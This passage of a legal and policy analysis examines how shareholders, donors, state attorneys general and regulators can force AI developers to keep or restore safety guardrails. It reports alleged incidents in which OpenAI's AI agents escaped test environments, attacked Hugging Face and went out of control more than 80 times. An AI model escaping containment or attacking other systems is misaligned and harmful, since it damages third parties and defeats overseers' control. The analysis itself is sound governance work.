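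The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the directors for having no system to oversee aircraft safety and for ignoring the warning of the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million. Because the shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, the directors' insurers paid the money to the company, and the passengers' families got none of it.

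Model safety is as central to an AI developer as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees on safety, so a shareholder would probably have to prove that directors ignored warnings. Nobody has shown publicly that OpenAI's directors knew of the agents' escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. If staff never told the directors, they would have a good defense, provided the reporting system was serious. The Caremark rule gives directors a strong reason to set up reporting lines and act on what they hear, but a weaker reason to look for problems that nobody has reported.

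New laws may make these claims easier to win. Delaware courts have mostly applied the duty of oversight to cases where a company broke the law, and have rarely held directors liable for misjudging a business risk. Until 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework usually broke only a promise. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so directors who knowingly let management ignore one are letting the company break the law.

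Before suing, a shareholder can demand to inspect board minutes and the papers that directors received. The company has five business days to respond, after which the shareholder can go to court. Since 2025, Delaware has mostly limited these inspections to formal board documents. A shareholder might learn that the directors never discussed a safety filter, but not why an engineer switched it off.

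Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders who sue because they think a public benefit corporation (PBC) has neglected its purpose must also together hold at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

An investor could buy about 24,100 Anthropic shares for $2 million at the offering price of $83, which many investment funds could afford. OpenAI is unlisted, and 2% of it was worth about $10 billion in October 2025, based on the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. A listing would therefore open OpenAI to suits from far more investors. But its certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and a court would have to decide whether section 367 covers suits over that rule or only suits over the usual duty to balance interests.

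Even a shareholder with enough shares would struggle to win a suit, because the law protects almost any informed and disinterested decision. Directors without a conflict of interest will rarely owe damages for getting the balance wrong, so the plaintiff would mostly be asking for a court order. Shareholders who want more profit can bring the same kind of suit against a board that restores an expensive guardrail, and they have a stronger financial reason to sue.

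Investors in a listed company can also sue if it misled them, for instance by describing a safeguard it had already dropped. If they win, they get money for the fall in the share price, but the safeguard may stay off.

### A donor's lawsuit

Donors normally have less power over a charity than shareholders have over a company, because enforcing a charity's purpose is mainly the attorney general's job. To sue, a donor needs a special ground, such as conditions attached to the gift. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, claimed his donations came with such conditions. At trial he accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them.

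Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had carried no conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

The jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) notes that the verdict form covered only the time limit, so the jurors did not rule on his allegations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict, citing a substantial amount of evidence for it. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would first have to convince that court that he had sued in time.

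Musk's suit forced OpenAI's leaders to testify and hand over documents, including about the safety committee's requests to delay models, but none of the remedies he wanted would have restored a particular guardrail. Few donors could pay for a case on that scale, and Musk also owns a rival AI company.

Musk had also named California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in the case. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked to be dismissed, partly because the Eleventh Amendment protects states from most suits in federal court. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project later urged him to use his own authority to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, arguing that Musk's lawsuit had uncovered new evidence of the company's disregard for its nonprofit status.

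### Attorneys general after the Hugging Face attack

Fifteen other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that OpenAI preserve its documents, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. The last demand amounted to asking for a new guardrail. A letter cannot compel a company to add one, but it does make destroying documents afterwards riskier.

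California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

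By mid-November Bonta was accusing OpenAI of stonewalling. He said it had sent public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, a company can gain weeks by answering a subpoena narrowly, because the state then has to go to court for the rest. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice has also served a subpoena, a year after it let the restructuring go ahead.

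On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names no director as a defendant, though it leaves room to add up to 100 more defendants.

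The complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted, since it could include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into another company.

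OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. These give a judge reason to think an order is less necessary now, but they do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people before the attack.

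California is seeking civil penalties, the profits from the allegedly risky practices and a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. An order could force the company to restore a guardrail, for example by forbidding cyber evaluations unless the monitors are running. Anyone at OpenAI who knowingly disobeyed would risk contempt of court. But the state must first win the case or persuade a judge to grant a temporary order, and a trial could be years away.

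The state argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a danger to the community that a court can order someone to remove. Governments have used this theory against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. The state also argues that OpenAI's statements about safety were unfair or deceptive. This second theory is better suited to cases where a company drops a guardrail, because a company that advertises a safeguard and then removes it has made a claim that is no longer true. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misled customer as a violation, so the total could become very large.

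The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture at OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The complaint's title page cites consumer-protection and nuisance law, not his 2025 agreement with the company. Those laws apply to any business, so he could also use them against Anthropic, which has no such agreement. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that his office was examining both companies in September.

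People who suffer harm can sue for compensation too. Reuters counts more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight states have also sued, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. Directors may keep a guardrail to avoid large payments, but each of these cases began after the alleged harm.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

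Several governments now regulate how developers change their safety frameworks. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

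| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| After a change to the framework | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days of a material change | Much the same as California | Send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why |
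| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Part for the board | Directors receive employees' anonymous safety reports at least quarterly | No vote on changes | The company assigns oversight of major risks to a board committee or similar body |

None of the three requires directors to approve the removal of a safeguard or forbids a company from weakening its framework. A developer can publish a looser rule with a thin justification and then lawfully follow it. SB 53 does forbid a developer from ignoring its published framework or making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following it. Management must therefore either keep a promise or withdraw it in public, where directors, employees and customers can object.

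SB 53's $1 million fine is a weak deterrent for a company as rich as OpenAI. The law may matter more because it makes ignoring a framework illegal, which could support a shareholder's suit, and because it protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General. At Larkfield, an engineer who got no answer from a director could go to the Attorney General instead.

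The EU has stronger powers. The European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, and can fine a company that does not comply. This comes closest to a regulator ordering a company to restore a guardrail, but the Commission would usually evaluate the model and talk with the company first, and its powers cover only models available in Europe. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but it must still obey the AI Act.

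Illinois has taken up frontier AI in its own measure, SB 315. Once a company publishes a changed framework for California, anyone can read it. Another state's law therefore adds most if it shortens the deadline, raises the fine or gives directors a duty.

California's law has already produced one dispute over whether a company followed its framework. Not For Private Gain notes that critics accused OpenAI of breaking the state's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A violation is much harder for a prosecutor to prove if the framework says only that safeguards must be "sufficient" than if it says a filter must run on every request.

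The state laws also face opposition in Washington. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, although an executive order alone cannot repeal a state law. Members of Congress have been debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker national one, directors would lose the 30-day rule.

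### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the name Trump prefers for AI. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The one-page text calls for four layers of protection at each company. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee oversees the controls and receives reports from both the internal team and the outsider. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the committee must ensure the company fixes any problems.

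The outside reports could be the most useful part of the accord, because they would give directors information that management did not control. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so a company could choose a lenient evaluator and give it little to examine.

The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would not be fined, but it might still face a deception claim like California's if it falsely told customers that an independent committee was overseeing its models.

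Since the companies signed the accord, OpenAI has announced contracts with four outside assessors, and the testing organisation METR has examined Anthropic's internal data. The accord probably had little to do with either step. Anthropic had committed itself to outside evaluators earlier in September, and both companies already had board committees on safety. A committee would be a bigger change at xAI's parent, SpaceX, but Musk can replace a majority of SpaceX's directors, so the committee's members could hardly be independent of him.

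The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning their own standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Shared standards would make it harder for a company to pick an easy test, though the companies would write the standards for themselves.

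### A published safeguard quietly dropped

Suppose Larkfield is now large enough for the state laws to apply, has listed its shares and has signed the EU code. In its published framework, it promises to run a filter against toxic-chemical requests on every model. On 1 February 2027, its managers switch the filter off without changing the framework, and this time no director acts.

Larkfield is breaking the California and New York laws from that day, because it is not following its own framework. Its website is also misleading customers. But nobody outside knows. The disclosure deadlines help only if management amends the framework, and it has not, so there is no new version to publish.

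In this scenario, a journalist reveals on 1 March that the filter is off. The dates below assume that Bonta acts as quickly as he did after Hugging Face disclosed its attack, and that a shareholder suit takes as long as Boeing's, measured from the second crash to the settlement.

| Outside party | What it could compel | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A copy of any amended framework | 8 February, if managers had confirmed an amendment on 1 February |
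| California and New York | Publication of the amendment and the reasons | 3 March, on the same condition |
| Shareholders, by inspection | A response to a demand for board papers | About 8 March |
| California's Attorney General | A lawsuit seeking restoration and penalties | About 1 July, with a court order later |
| Shareholders, by lawsuit | Payment to Larkfield, if they can prove bad faith | About November 2029 |
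| Auditor under the White House accord | Nothing | At its next audit, if it checks the filter |

Larkfield is not a charity, so it has no donors who could sue. The European Commission could demand information as soon as it read the story, but Larkfield could probably restore the filter before the Commission finished an evaluation.

The result might differ at OpenAI, whose official SB 53 document omits its promise to halt development of a Critical model. If management broke that promise, it could argue that SB 53 does not enforce promises found only in the Preparedness Framework. The state could answer that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a framework under the law, or that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

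The journalist's call may work faster than any of these legal powers, as a reporter's questions about chatbot rules did at Meta. Larkfield's managers could restore the filter on 2 March, 29 days after they switched it off. The Attorney General could still seek penalties for those 29 days.
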